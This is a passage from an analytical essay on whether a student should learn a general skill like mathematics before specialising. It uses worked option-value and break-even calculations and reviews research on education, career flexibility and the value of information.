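| Mathematics, then a wrong skill | 20 |
| Anything else | 0 |

Suppose first that she will find out her goal between the two periods. If she specialises early, she has to guess which skill she will need. She has a one in four chance of guessing right, in which case she continues with the same skill and ends up with 100. Otherwise she switches to the right skill for the second period and ends up with 50. Specialising early is therefore worth ¼ × 100 + ¾ × 50, or 62.5, on average. If she studies mathematics first, she can add the right skill in the second period and end up with 80 whatever her goal is, which is 17.5 more than the average from specialising early.

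Now suppose she never finds out. If she picks one skill and studies it for both periods, she has a one in four chance of 100, which is worth 25. Studying two different skills for one period each gives her a one in two chance of 50, which is also worth 25. If she studies mathematics and then picks a skill at random, she gets 80 a quarter of the time and 20 the rest of the time, which is worth 20 + 15, or 35. That is still 10 more than she gets without mathematics.

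This lead of 10 is robustness, since she has it even if she never finds out her goal. It comes from the 20 she gets when she picks the wrong skill after studying mathematics. The other 7.5 of the lead is option value, because she gets it only if she can choose her second course after finding out her goal. Finding out her goal in time raises the value of studying mathematics first by 45, from 35 to 80, but it also raises the value of specialising early by 37.5, from 25 to 62.5, so only the difference of 7.5 is a reason to prefer mathematics.

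The advantage of mathematics is much smaller than the increase of 45, because an early specialist who guessed wrong can still switch, although she has wasted a period. If she were instead locked into an apprenticeship for both periods, the news would be of no use to her, and specialising early would be worth 25 with or without it. Mathematics would then be ahead by 55 when the news arrives, and 45 of that would be option value. This case is closer to the forest, which nobody can restore after clearing it.

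The timing of the news changes the result, as the table shows for a student who is free to switch.

| When she finds out her goal | Specialising first | Mathematics first | Lead of mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first period | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Between the periods | 62.5 | 80 | 17.5 |
| After the second period | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Never | 25 | 35 | 10 |

If the news arrives after the second period, she has already chosen both courses and cannot use it, so the option value disappears and only the 10 points of robustness remain. If the news arrives before she starts, she should study the right skill for both periods, and choosing the general skill would lose her 20 points.

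If there is a 40% chance that the news will arrive between the periods, and otherwise she will never find out, mathematics keeps its 10 points of robustness and has an option value of 40% of 7.5, or 3.

The news also doesn't have to be certain. Suppose that between the periods a careers adviser will name her true goal 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. If she has studied mathematics and follows the advice, she can expect 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62. If she has specialised, there is a 25% chance that the adviser will confirm her choice, and continuing is then worth 70. Otherwise she will switch. There is then a 70% chance that her new skill is right and a 10% chance that her old one was, and either would give her 50, so switching is worth 40. Overall, specialising is worth 47.5, which is 14.5 less than mathematics, so this imperfect advice gives mathematics an option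 value of 4.5.

The robustness depends on mathematics being useful even to someone who has learned the wrong skill. The figure of 20 may be too high for a career like translating, because there is little evidence that studying mathematics helps people with unrelated work. If the figure were 0, mathematics without news would be worth a quarter of 80, or 20, which is 5 less than specialising. With news between the periods, it would still be worth 80 and lead by 17.5, because she would never add the wrong skill. The argument depends more on premise 4 the weaker premise 3 is, and with a figure of 0 it would rest entirely on premise 4, since she would need better than about a 22% chance of hearing in time.

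The choices also differ in risk, which the averages don't show. If the student never finds out her goal, mathematics guarantees her at least 20, while choosing a single skill for both periods leaves her with nothing three times out of four. She might therefore choose mathematics even if its expected value were slightly lower. This preference for safety would give her no reason to expect that she will one day know what she wants.

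### Options in schooling

Economists have tried to measure the value of options in education. In *Education and Investment in Human Capital*, Weisbrod (1962) argued that earlier estimates undervalued school because they compared the earnings of people who stopped at different levels. Finishing high school improves a pupil's job prospects, but it also gives her the opportunity to go to college. He called the value of this opportunity a "financial option".

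Weisbrod's calculation starts from the ordinary return on the cost of high school, which other economists had put at about 14% a year for white men in American cities in 1939. The return on finishing college was about 9%, or 4 points more than the money would have earned elsewhere if the alternative paid 5%. College cost 2.7 times as much as high school, and 24% of male high-school graduates completed it. Multiplying the 4 points by 2.7 and by 24% adds 2.6 points to the return on high school. Counting students who started college without finishing adds another 0.8 points, for a total of 17.4%. The same method raises the return on elementary school from 35% to about 54%. When Weisbrod allowed for the years that pass before anyone reaches college, the returns fell to 16.8% for high school and 47.3% for elementary school.

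Weisbrod's calculation mostly measures how useful school is as a prerequisite. These additions are not option value in the sense of the two-period example, because nobody in the calculation gains new information. A pupil who had always been certain she would go to college would need to finish high school just as much as one who was undecided. Weisbrod also acknowledged that selection probably inflates the ordinary returns he started from.

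He described another benefit that is closer to the student's reason for learning mathematics. New technology can make a worker's skills obsolete, and people with more education can probably adjust more easily. He called this a "hedging" option and thought it favoured a general academic curriculum over early specialisation. In support, he cited figures showing that employers were increasingly giving further training to people who already had more education. The training cost per worker with only an elementary education was 38% of the cost per college-educated worker in 1939, and 28% in 1958.

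This evidence compares more schooling with less, so it does not show that a general course prepares people better than a specialised course of the same length. Employers may also have chosen to train workers who were already the most able. Hedging also protects someone whose job changes while her goal stays the same. A general skill might help just as much when the goal changes, but these figures cannot show whether it does.

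Stange (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment*, separates the value of responding to news from the value of college as a planned series of steps. In an invented example, the first half of a degree would leave a student $10,000 worse off than going straight to work. The second half would leave her either $50,000 better off or $50,000 worse off, with equal probability, and she would learn which after the first half. If she had to commit to the whole degree, she would expect to lose $10,000, so she should not enrol. If she can leave halfway, she has a 50% chance of gaining $50,000 from the second half and can expect to gain $15,000 overall, so she should enrol even though she has an even chance of dropping out.

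Stange used the school and college records of 2,055 American men, most of whom would have finished high school in 1992. In his model, a student decides each year whether to continue. Before each decision, he learns something about his ability from his grades and finds out about any unexpected changes, such as an illness or a good job offer. Stange estimated how these things affected students' decisions, then simulated what the same men would do if they had to commit to a certain amount of college before enrolling.

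Being able to decide year by year was worth an average of $14,900 in 1992 dollars, or 14% of the total value of the opportunity to go to college. It was worth most, about $25,000, to men with expected grades in the middle of the range, whose decisions depended most on what they learned. It was worth about $12,000 to the men with the highest expected grades and only about $300 to those with the lowest, who would rarely go to college anyway. Similarly, a student who is already almost sure that she wants to be an engineer has little to gain from waiting to learn more about her goal.

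About 60% of the option value came from what students learned in their first year. When Stange changed some of the model's assumptions, the option value stayed between 12% and 19% of the value of the opportunity to go to college, but its dollar value rose as high as $44,600. The estimate may be too high if students could predict their grades better than the model assumes. The model also treats leaving college as final, although 16% to 29% of the men who left or did not enrol returned a year later, depending on when they had stopped.

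Other models include different options. *Option Value and Transitions in a Model of Postsecondary Education* considers students who can drop out or move to a harder or easier college while keeping part of what they have learned. What they keep is similar to a general skill, since it remains useful after a change of plan. In this model, option value accounts for a large share of the returns to education after high school. *The Option Value of Human Capital* considers graduates' option to take jobs that do not require a degree, which limits how badly a degree can turn out.

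None of these estimates measures the option value of mathematics. The men in Stange's study could respond to new information by staying in college or leaving, and that information was mostly about their abilities and circumstances, with little about what they wanted for its own sake. His result does show that people often learn something worth waiting for partway through their education, which makes premise 4 more plausible for a student than for someone whose training is nearly over.

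But the students in his model had to enrol to get their grades, so someone who went straight to work would not have learned how good he was at college. In the two-period example, by contrast, the student finds out her goal whatever she studies. If she had to start training as a nurse to find out whether she wanted to be one, she would still not know after a period of mathematics, and mathematics would lose the option value that made it look so good.

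## What is given up by learning a general skill

The argument's fifth premise is that no other use of the learning time is more valuable than learning the general skill. The most obvious alternative is to learn a specific skill for whichever goal looks most likely. A student who does this may be wrong about the goal, but if she is fairly sure of it, the general skill may not be worth the delay. She can also hire people who have the general skill when she needs it.

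### The break-even rule

In the two-period example, the four careers were equally likely. Suppose instead that the student leans towards nursing, which has probability *p* of being her goal. She still finds out her goal between the two periods. Starting with nursing gives her 100 if it is her goal and 50 if she has to switch, so its expected value is 100*p* + 50(1 − *p*), or 50 + 50*p*. Starting with mathematics gives her 80 whatever her goal is.

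Mathematics is therefore better only if *p* is below 60%. When *p* is 25%, mathematics is worth 17.5 more than starting with nursing, as before. When *p* is 80%, starting with nursing is worth 90, which is 10 more than mathematics.

The calculation is simple because she will spend the second period on the right skill in either case, which is worth 50. Only the first period differs. A first period of nursing adds 50 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, while a first period of mathematics adds 30 for certain. Since 30 is 0.6 of 50, mathematics wins if *p* is below 0.6. More generally, learning the general skill first is better if:

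(what a period of general learning adds) ÷ (what a period of the right specific learning adds) > *p*

A student's decision depends only on the probability she gives her most likely career. If she gives nursing a 50% chance, her decision is the same whether the other 50% is on one other career or spread over thirty.

The rule assumes that a specific skill is worthless to someone who ends up in another career. If a period of nursing were worth 10 to such a person, perhaps because it had taught her to deal with the public, starting with nursing would be worth 60 + 40*p*. Mathematics would then be the better first choice only if *p* were below 0.5.

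The rule also depends on her finding out her goal in time. If she never does, two periods of nursing are worth 100*p*, and mathematics followed by nursing is worth 80*p* + 20(1 − *p*), so mathematics wins if *p* is below 0.5. But if mathematics is worth nothing to someone with the wrong skill, mathematics followed by nursing is worth only 80*p*, and mathematics never wins.

### Adding up the costs

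The example already includes one cost of general learning, lost depth, because a student who starts with mathematics can never reach 100. Three other costs are missing:

- **A later start.** Suppose anyone who begins the right skill in the second period loses 10 because she enters the career late. This applies to a student who started with mathematics and to one who guessed wrong.
- **Decay.** Suppose the student forgets a third of her mathematics before she has a use for it, so that it adds 20 instead of 30.
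- **Lost compounding.** Someone who trains early may get a good first job, learn from it and then get a better one. Suppose this makes two periods of the right skill worth 120 instead of 100.

| Costs included | Mathematics first | Nursing first | Mathematics wins if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost depth only | 80 | 50 + 50*p* | 60% |
| Also a later start | 70 | 40 + 60*p* | 50% |
| Also decay | 70 | 50 + 50*p* | 40% |
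| Also lost compounding | 80 | 50 + 70*p* | 43% |
| All four | 60 | 40 + 80*p* | 25% |

With all four drawbacks included, the break-even point equals the probability of each career in the original example. Mathematics then loses what looked like a comfortable advantage, even for a student who thinks all four careers are equally likely. The numbers are invented, but none of the drawbacks is extreme.

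Having more time ahead can strengthen the case for learning the general skill first. Suppose there are three periods, and spending the first on mathematics raises the value of each later period spent on the right skill from 50 to 80. Starting with mathematics is then worth 160 and three periods of nursing are worth 150, so she should start with mathematics even if she is certain to become a nurse. For most children, reading probably raises the value of later periods enough to justify learning it first, but it is much more doubtful that a year of advanced mathematics does so for a nurse.

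Training a language model in a general skill can also damage abilities it already has, as Huan and colleagues found with brief training by imitation.

### General and vocational education over a working life

A specific skill can decay too, because its owner forgets it or because employers stop needing it. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people with vocational education do better than those with general education when they are young and worse later. It used a mid-1990s survey that recorded people's schooling and employment and tested their literacy and numeracy. The main sample was men aged 16 to 65 who had finished secondary school and were no longer studying, in 11 countries with large vocational systems.

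At 16, men with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than men with a vocational education. The gap narrowed by 2.1 points with every ten years of age, so the men with a general education moved ahead at about 49, or at 54 after adjusting for differences in test scores. The pattern was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where many pupils train as apprentices. It was absent in four countries with little vocational schooling, taken together, including the United States.

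The survey did not follow the same men as they aged, so Hanushek and colleagues compared older men with younger ones. They assumed that the kinds of men who chose each type of education had not changed in ways the survey could not measure. They found no sign that differences in literacy or mothers' education had changed enough to explain the result. They are less confident about the gap at 16, because men who choose vocational courses may differ in other ways that affect how easily they find a first job.

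The older men might also have stopped work because their jobs had worn them out. Hanushek and colleagues checked this in a 2006 German survey of more than 118,000 men by leaving out occupations in which most workers often stand. Among the remaining men, those with a general education started 13.6 points behind, moved ahead at 43 and were 11.5 points ahead by 65.

They also studied Austrian men who lost their jobs when a plant closed, since a closure does not depend on whether a particular worker wants to retire. They matched 3,417 of these men with similar men whose plants had stayed open. After a closure, manual workers under 50 kept up their employment better than office workers of the same age, but manual workers aged 50 to 55 did worse than their office counterparts. The records did not show education, so the researchers used manual work as a proxy for vocational training, although most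 office workers had vocational training too. When they measured the losses in percentage points instead of as a share of the matched men's employment, the older manual and office workers did equally well.

Hanushek and colleagues also estimated lifetime earnings in the three apprenticeship countries, discounting later earnings by 3% a year. The total was 24% higher for general education in Germany and 6% higher in Denmark, but 8% higher for vocational education in Switzerland. They suggest that vocational education did better in Switzerland because the economy grew more slowly there, so specific skills took longer to become outdated. With only three countries, this explanation is little more than a guess, and the totals depend on the uncertain gap at 16.

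These results suggest that early specialisation is riskier than the break-even rule implies, because even the right specific skill can lose value later. But they compare whole types of schooling, so they do not show how much a year of mathematics would help. They also concern changes in the demand for skills, and the men's own goals may not have changed. Specific skills can also be useful in other occupations. Hanushek and colleagues cite earlier research showing that German apprentices often change occupations and can take many of their skills with them.

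General education may have helped partly by making later training easier. Of the men with a general education, 37% had taken career-related training in the previous year, compared with 30% of those with a vocational education. The researchers could not tell whether general education itself made men more adaptable or just made it easier for them to learn the next specific skill.

### How fast technical skills lose value

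Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, directly measured how demand for skills changed, using about 22.7 million American online job adverts from 2007 and 2019. For each occupation, they calculated the share of adverts that listed each skill in each year, then added up the sizes of the changes to get a score. For example, if the share listing Adobe Flash fell from 30% to zero and the share listing Python rose from 10% to 30%, the changes would add 0.3 and 0.2 to the score.

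In 2019, 47% of adverts for computing and mathematical jobs listed at least one skill that had been rare or absent in 2007. In fields such as education and law, fewer than 20% did. The study behind these figures also gave each degree subject a score based on the jobs its graduates held in their mid-twenties.

| Degree subject | Rate of skill change |
|---|---|
| Computer science | 4.06 |
| Engineering | 3.52 |
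| Business | 3.30 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 2.85 |
| History | 2.69 |
| Education | 1.84 |

Mathematics graduates went into jobs that changed much more slowly than those of computer science graduates, and only a little faster than those of history graduates. This fits the idea that mathematics keeps its value, but the score measures how much the jobs changed, not what the graduates had learned. Teaching jobs changed least of all, although teacher training is fairly specialized.

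Pay followed a similar pattern. Early in their careers, computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than graduates in a comparison group that left out business and the other sciences. By age 50, their lead had fallen to 33%. Business graduates' lead fell from about 38% to 20%. Among people with high scores on an aptitude test, graduates in technical and scientific subjects at first earned much more than other graduates, but their lead had disappeared by age 34.

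The decline was tied more to technical jobs than to technical degrees. Graduates in other subjects who worked in computing or engineering started with a lead of nearly 40%, which fell to 20% within a decade. Computer science and engineering graduates who did other kinds of work pulled further ahead as they got older. Deming and Noray acknowledge that unmeasured ability could explain some of this, but so could technical degrees teaching some general skills along with the specific ones.

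Graduates with technical degrees still earned more at 50 than those with general degrees. Their shrinking advantage makes a specific skill less valuable than starting salaries suggest, but learning such a skill isn't a bad choice for someone who is fairly sure she wants the work. The job adverts end in 2019, so they don't show how language models have since changed the demand for programming or mathematics.

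### Advice on flexible career capital

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours advises people who want to do as much good as they can through their work. It calls the skills, qualifications, contacts and savings that help someone later "career capital". Its early advice strongly favoured flexible career capital, which is useful in many careers.

80,000 Hours' *How important is keeping your options open?* bases its advice on a rough estimate of the value of being able to switch causes. Several people who compared charities were asked how much more effective the best recommended charity would be in two years, and their answers ranged from 50% to 300%. The article argues that if the best cause to work on improved at a similar rate, someone who could switch causes would do six times as much good over ten years as someone who could not.

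The difference is sixfold only if the best option doubles in value about every two years for the whole decade. If it improved by 50% every two years, the lowest figure in the survey, the person who could switch would do only about 2.6 times as much good. The author also gave two reasons against waiting: people may lose motivation if they put off doing good, and someone has to try things for others to learn from.

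The appendix to 80,000 Hours' *Why and how to keep your options open* gives a simpler illustration. Someone does one unit of good every five years for 40 years, which totals 8 units. If an option twice as good appears after five years and she can take it, her total is 15. If she can move every five years to an option twice as good as her last, her total is 255.

These totals compare someone who can switch immediately with someone who can never switch. Suppose instead that the specialist can retrain in five years once the better option appears. She does 1 unit of good in each of the first two periods and 2 in each of the other six, for a total of 14. If the flexible person spends her first five years building general skills and doing no good, she also ends up with 14, so flexibility gives her no advantage even though the better option is still twice as good.

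The organisation at first strongly favoured flexible career capital, but later advised people to consider entering important fields directly before committing to management consulting, according to a critique by Adekoya, Tan and Michael B. on the Effective Altruism Forum. The organisation's staff argued that someone interested in policy would usually do better at a leading think tank than at a consultancy, because the think tank has nearly as much prestige and she would also gain knowledge and contacts that she could use in policy later.

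One critic replied that the organisation's favoured careers had changed before and could change again. Politics became a recommended career only after some people who might have gone into it had chosen something else. The critic also pointed out that few new graduates can get a job at a leading think tank, so most face a harder choice between general and specific experience.

The two sides disagree partly about *p*. Someone confident about which problems will matter in ten years should learn specific skills for working on them, while someone who expects priorities to change has more reason to stay flexible. The two sides also disagree about how much general experience adds. Adekoya and colleagues think the most flexible job is probably not the best preparation for any particular career. They also note that career capital has no clear unit, so it is hard to say how much more one job provides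 than another.

Learning a general skill first can delay someone's main work, which may be a disadvantage in fields where people do their best work fairly young. Physicists who won Nobel prizes between 1901 and 2008 were 37 on average when they did the prizewinning research. Someone who spends years preparing to do good may also lose interest in doing it. Pettigrew would ask how much weight her earlier goal should have by then, but her preparation was wasted as far as that goal is concerned.

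### Paying to keep doors open

People may keep options open even when they lose more than they gain by doing so. *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) tested this in four experiments with a computer game. Players had a limited number of clicks and earned money by clicking inside one of three rooms. Moving to another room used up a click. In one version, all three doors stayed available. In another, a door shrank each time the player clicked elsewhere and vanished after 15 clicks unless the player went back to it.

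Players in the second version kept going back to stop doors from vanishing, and they earned about 15% less as a result. They still did this when switching rooms also cost them money. Later researchers have described the game as extremely demanding, so players may have wasted some of those clicks because a good strategy was hard to work out.

Shin writes in *Three essays in marketing*, the thesis that includes this research, that the last experiment gives initial evidence of a type of loss aversion, meaning that people dislike losing something more than they would like gaining it. The players seem to have been trying to avoid losing a room more than to stay flexible. A student who cannot bear to give up mathematics may have the same motive, so her reluctance is poor evidence that the subject is worth another year.

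Fitz-Claridge (1999), in the parenting journal *Taking Children Seriously*, complains about people who keep their options open at every stage of life. They take school exams in case they want to continue to the next level, go to university to get a good job, then put up with the job to have a secure retirement. Her friend Henry has lived like this for so long that he has few interests left and is afraid of retiring.

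Another acquaintance, Patrick, hated his medical degree at Cambridge. He had taken it on a mentor's advice, to keep his options open in case he wanted to become a Member of Parliament. He became neither a politician nor a doctor. Fitz-Claridge argues that people who always do the standard thing never develop interests of their own, so trying to keep their options open leaves them with fewer. If she is right, general learning can itself prevent the goal from becoming clear, and following the advice that depends on premise 4 can make that premise false.

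Two unhappy acquaintances are too few to show how often this happens, and she does not consider people who regret specialising too soon. But she does identify a gap in the usual advice, which includes no point at which to stop.

The break-even rule provides one, because it applies to each new period separately. Suppose the student in the original example has a third period and doesn't find out her goal until just before it. After one period of mathematics, another would add 10, a fifth of what a period of the right specific skill would add. Each career has a probability of a quarter, which is more than a fifth, so she should now guess and start on one of them, even though she knows no more about her goal than before.

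### A child's open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, meaning that parents should not close off important choices before their children are old enough to make them. In *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, Bandman (2001) uses the American court case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* as a test of this right. The court allowed Amish parents to withdraw their children from ordinary school after the eighth grade and train them in Amish vocational and farming schools.

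The break-even rule cannot settle which school a child should attend when the schooling itself can change what she wants. Suppose Amish parents think their daughter is 80% likely to choose farming after farm training, but only 40% likely after ordinary school. The break-even probability is 60%, so the rule favours farm training if they use the first figure and ordinary school if they use the second. Feinberg's proposal gives a reason not to let the parents decide the matter by shaping her goal.

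In *The child's right to an open future?* (2003), Mills objected to Feinberg's idea, arguing that time spent on one option closes off others. A child with ten free hours a week can spend them all on the violin, or one hour on each of ten activities. The violinist gives up nine activities, but the other child will probably never be good enough to play professionally. Neither child has kept every future open, and we can't tell which of them has the better choices by counting activities.

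Some philosophers would drop the idea of a child's right to an open future. *No right to an open future* (2025) argues that justified claims about this right rest on the child's interests or on other rights that few people dispute, and that talk of the right hides the considerations that matter. This seems sensible for decisions about what to learn. Parents still have to compare what the violin would give their child with what the other activities would, even if one choice is described as more open.

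### Buying a skill instead of learning it

The student can also hire someone who knows mathematics, or use a machine that can do it. Suppose this help would add 25 to her result in any career, compared with 30 if she had learned mathematics herself. The help adds less because it costs money and she sometimes explains the problem badly. Learning mathematics then gains her only 5 more than getting help would. That is a tenth of what a period of the right specific skill adds, so the break-even point falls from 60% to 10%. With four equally likely careers, a specific skill has a 25% chance of being the right one, so she should start with a specific skill and get help with the mathematics later.

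Buying also lets her wait until she knows her goal, so she never pays for mathematics that turns out to be useless to her.

Mathematical help is already easy to get. Ren and colleagues' results show that even a fairly small language model can solve most school competition problems, and people can use much larger models for a modest fee. A student choosing a course now also has to consider that such help will probably be cheaper and better by the time she starts work.

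But language models can translate and write programs too, so some specific skills are also becoming easier to buy. The break-even rule depends on the ratio between the gains from the two kinds of learning. If machines halved what she gained from learning either mathematics or the right specific skill, the break-even point would still be 60%. Mathematics becomes a worse choice only if it is easier to buy than the specific skills that compete with it. A nurse, for instance, can more easily get a machine to work out a dose than to wash a patient.

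Hiring someone who knows mathematics also helps only when mathematics is needed as a tool. A student who needs a mathematics grade to get into an engineering degree cannot pay someone else to sit the exam. The evidence that studying mathematics improves thinking in general is weak, but if it does, hiring someone would not give her that benefit.

She may also need some mathematics to use the help well. In Wentworth's card game, a program can do the row reduction instantly, but the player first has to notice that row reduction applies. Suppose hired mathematical help adds only 10 for someone who knows no mathematics, and 25 for someone who has spent a tenth of a period on the basics. Learning the basics gains her 15, and she gives up at most 5, which is what that time would add if spent on the right specific skill. The remaining nine tenths of a mathematics course would add only 5 more, so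 she would do better to spend that time on a specific skill if her best guess has more than about an 11% chance of being right.

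## Finding out the goal instead of building skill

The student could also spend her time finding out what she wants. Graham advised undecided students to do this first, by trying out work that interests them, and only then to stay upwind. If time spent this way is worth more to her than time spent on mathematics, premise 5 fails even when no specific skill is worth learning yet.

### What information is worth

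The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by learning something before it chooses. It is highest when the source always names the true goal:

value of perfect information = (the sum, over all goals, of probability of the goal × value of the best choice for that goal) − (expected value of the best choice made without knowing the goal)

In the two-period example, a student who will never find out her goal does best by studying mathematics and then guessing at a skill, which is worth 35. If someone told her the goal before she started, she could study the right skill for both periods and get 100. Perfect information is therefore worth 65 to her, and she should give up at most that much for any test, adviser or period of reflection.

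Real sources make mistakes, so their value depends on what she would do after each thing they might tell her:

value of imperfect information = (the sum, over all possible reports, of probability of the report × expected value of the best choice after that report) − (expected value of the best choice without a report)

Suppose a careers adviser names her true goal 70% of the time, before the first period. She should then study the named skill for both periods, which is worth 70, or 35 more than her best plan without advice. If the adviser is right only 40% of the time, she should study mathematics first and then the named skill. That is worth 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44, so the advice adds 9. Advice that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so it adds nothing.

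The value of imperfect information is never negative if the information is free. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The proof is that after each report, the student will pick whichever course then looks best, which is at least as good as any course she might have fixed beforehand. This holds for every report, so it also holds on average, and the average value of a fixed course over all the reports is its expected value today. Waiting for the report is strictly better if it might change her choice.

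The theorem needs several assumptions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion "clearly false" as a claim about information in general. The main assumptions are these:

- The information costs nothing in time, money or distress, and the same options are still available afterwards.
- The agent will revise its probabilities by the standard rule, will then choose the option with the highest expected value, and expects now that it will do both.
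- Getting the information does not change the facts on which the agent's success depends.

A student may be better off not seeing her mark if she expects that a bad one would make her panic and drop a subject that suits her. Taking an aptitude test can also leave her worse off if her parents will see the results and refuse to pay for nursing college.

Good's original proof assumes that the agent becomes certain of whatever it observes, but this assumption is easier to relax. A day on a hospital ward may only leave the student somewhat more inclined to think she would like nursing, without teaching her any fact she could state. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 2022) extends Good's result to uncertain evidence of this kind.

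The last assumption on the list causes more trouble when the information is about goals. If the day on the ward makes the student want to be a nurse, it has changed her goal as well as informed her about it. Good's theorem covers only goals that are fixed but unknown, so it gives no guarantee about an experience that creates the goal.

### Inquiry in the two-period example

Inquiry takes time, so the student has to compare it with what she could learn in that time. Suppose inquiry takes up the whole first period and always finds her goal. She can then study the right skill for one period, without having studied mathematics first, and ends up with 50.

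Suppose she studies mathematics first, and let *r* be the chance that her goal becomes clear between the periods without any effort from her. Mathematics is worth 80 if it does and 35 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 80*r* + 35(1 − *r*), or 35 + 45*r*. Inquiry is worth 50, so it is better than mathematics if *r* is below one third. Specialising first is worth 25 + 37.5*r*, which is always less than mathematics, so it does not affect the result.

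Suppose her goal will never become clear by itself, and inquiry finds it with probability *q*. If inquiry fails, she has one period left and has to guess among four skills. That guess has an expected value of a quarter of 50, or 12.5. Inquiry is worth 50*q* + 12.5(1 − *q*), or 12.5 + 37.5*q*. When *q* is above 0.6, this is more than the 35 she would get from mathematics.

Even if the inquiry fails, her goal may become clear, with probability *r*. If that probability does not depend on whether the inquiry failed, inquiry is the better choice when *q* is above (3 + *r*) ÷ (5 − 5*r*).

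| Chance that the goal becomes clear unaided | How often inquiry must succeed to beat mathematics |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 60% |
| 10% | more than 69% |
| 20% | more than 80% |
| One third or more | inquiry cannot win |

Premise 4 is therefore more important than it looked. Anyone who defends the usual advice has to believe that the student's goal will probably become clear without her working on it, which would give her little reason to spend a period on inquiry. If goals don't usually become clear by themselves, inquiry is a serious alternative to mathematics.

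These thresholds assume that inquiry takes a whole period, which is a long time. Suppose instead that she spends the first tenth of the first period visiting workplaces, and that whatever she studies in the rest of it adds nine tenths as much as a full period of study would. If she finds her goal, she can train for it almost from the start and ends up with 95. If she doesn't, and never will, she studies mathematics and ends up with 32.75 instead of 35. The visits are worth making if they have more than about a 4% chance of success. With a 30% chance, she ends up with 51 on average, slightly more than with a full period of inquiry that always succeeds.

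Even if she is certain to find out her goal between the periods anyway, the visits are worth making if their chance of success is more than one in six. They raise her result from 80 to 95 if they succeed and lower it by 3 if they fail. A short inquiry before choosing a course is much easier to justify than a year of introspection.

### When skill and inquiry support each other

The student gains less from knowing her goal when her skill is more useful to her without that knowledge. In the example, mathematics followed by a wrong skill is worth 20. If it were worth 60, mathematics would be worth 65 to a student who never found out her goal. Finding out would add only 15, so she would have no reason to spend a period on inquiry.

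If mathematics followed by a wrong skill were worth nothing, the news would add 60, and inquiry would be better than mathematics whenever *r* was below a half. With *r* at zero, her best alternative would be to guess one skill and study it for both periods. That would be worth 25, and inquiry would be better if it succeeded more than a third of the time. The evidence that mathematics helps people with unrelated work is weak, so these easier conditions for inquiry may be more accurate for someone who might become a translator.

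Inquiry is also worth more when it comes early, because its result can guide more of the later learning. Suppose she has three periods and will spend one of them on inquiry, which is now her only way to find out her goal. If she inquires first, she gets 100 if she succeeds, because she can study the right skill twice, and 35 if she fails. This is worth 35 + 65*q*. If she learns mathematics first, inquires second and studies a skill third, she gets 80 if the inquiry succeeds and 35 if it fails, which is worth 35 + 45*q*.

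Learning mathematics first makes sense only if it makes the inquiry at least about 1.44 times as likely to succeed. For example, if mathematics raised the chance from 40% to 60%, learning it first would be worth 62, against 61 for inquiring first. Mathematics could help this much if the student wants to work on whichever disease does the most harm and needs statistics to read the evidence. Calculus seems less likely to help her find out whether she enjoys looking after patients.

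The same activity can also build a specific skill and help her find out her goal. Suppose a period of nursing is the only way to find out whether nursing is her goal. There is a one in four chance that it is, in which case she continues and ends up with 100. If it isn't, she rules out nursing and guesses among the other three careers, with a one in three chance of 50. Starting with nursing is worth 25 + 12.5, or 37.5, slightly more than the 35 from mathematics, because she also learns whether nursing is her goal.

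### Early and late specialising in Britain

*Discovering One's Talent* (Malamud, 2009) tested whether students learn what suits them by taking courses. While still at school, English students usually applied to study one subject at university, and they then took little else. Scottish students typically took several subjects for two years before specialising. The two countries' labour markets were closely linked, so Malamud could compare what graduates did next.

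In his model, each course teaches a student some skill in a subject and gives her a rough idea of how well it suits her. When she graduates, she can work in a related field or switch to an unrelated one. If courses taught only skills, Scottish graduates should switch more often than English ones, since someone with two years of physics and one of law gives up less by becoming a lawyer than someone with three years of physics. If courses mainly showed students what suited them, English graduates should switch more often, because they had to choose a subject before trying the others.

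Malamud used university records of students who graduated in 1980. He sorted subjects and jobs into 12 broad fields and counted a graduate as switching if her job was in a different field from her degree. About 42% of Scottish graduates switched, and his preferred estimate was that the rate for English graduates was about 6 percentage points higher. This estimate relies on where students lived before university, because undecided English students might have gone to Scotland to keep their choices open.

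Two further comparisons support his explanation. Welsh undergraduates specialised as early as English ones, and he found no significant difference in how often the two groups switched. Postgraduates specialised at the same stage in England and Scotland, and he again found no significant difference after allowing for their first degrees. During university, 18% of Scottish students changed their main subject, compared with 7% of English students, so the Scottish students weren't simply less willing to change their minds.

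The result is less secure after adjusting for where graduates worked. Scottish employers may have preferred people with related degrees, which would reduce switching regardless of what students had learned about themselves. In a second paper, *Breadth vs. Depth* (2010), Malamud used a survey of 1980 graduates and found that the difference in switching in the first year was no longer significant after this adjustment. But the adjustment may hide a real effect, because people who switch fields may also choose different places to work.

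In that survey, graduates who switched earned about 7 percentage points less than others in their first year, but about the same six years later. On average, English and Scottish graduates did not differ significantly in earnings or in how beneficial they thought their degrees had been. Malamud suggests that the benefits of a better match may mostly lie outside wages, or that English graduates corrected many of their mistakes by switching. Another possibility is that a loss of skill offset the Scots' gains from better fit.

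This is fairly good evidence that trying several subjects teaches people something about what suits them, but it doesn't support learning mathematics first. The Scottish students sampled different fields, and Malamud's model doesn't include general skills. A student who spends a year on mathematics learns how well it suits her, but very little about whether law would. Malamud's measure of fit also combines talent with taste, so some of what the students learned was what they were good at, which may differ from what they wanted for its own sake.

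Sampling can mean spending more time on some options than on others. *Incentives to Discover Talent* models a person who can test one talent repeatedly or try several. Under simple assumptions about how talents vary, trying several is best however well the first attempt goes. When talents vary less regularly and people gain skill as they work, specialising can also help them discover their talents. A student who has only done beginners' exercises in ten subjects may not know what serious work in any of them is like.

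### Finding out what is right

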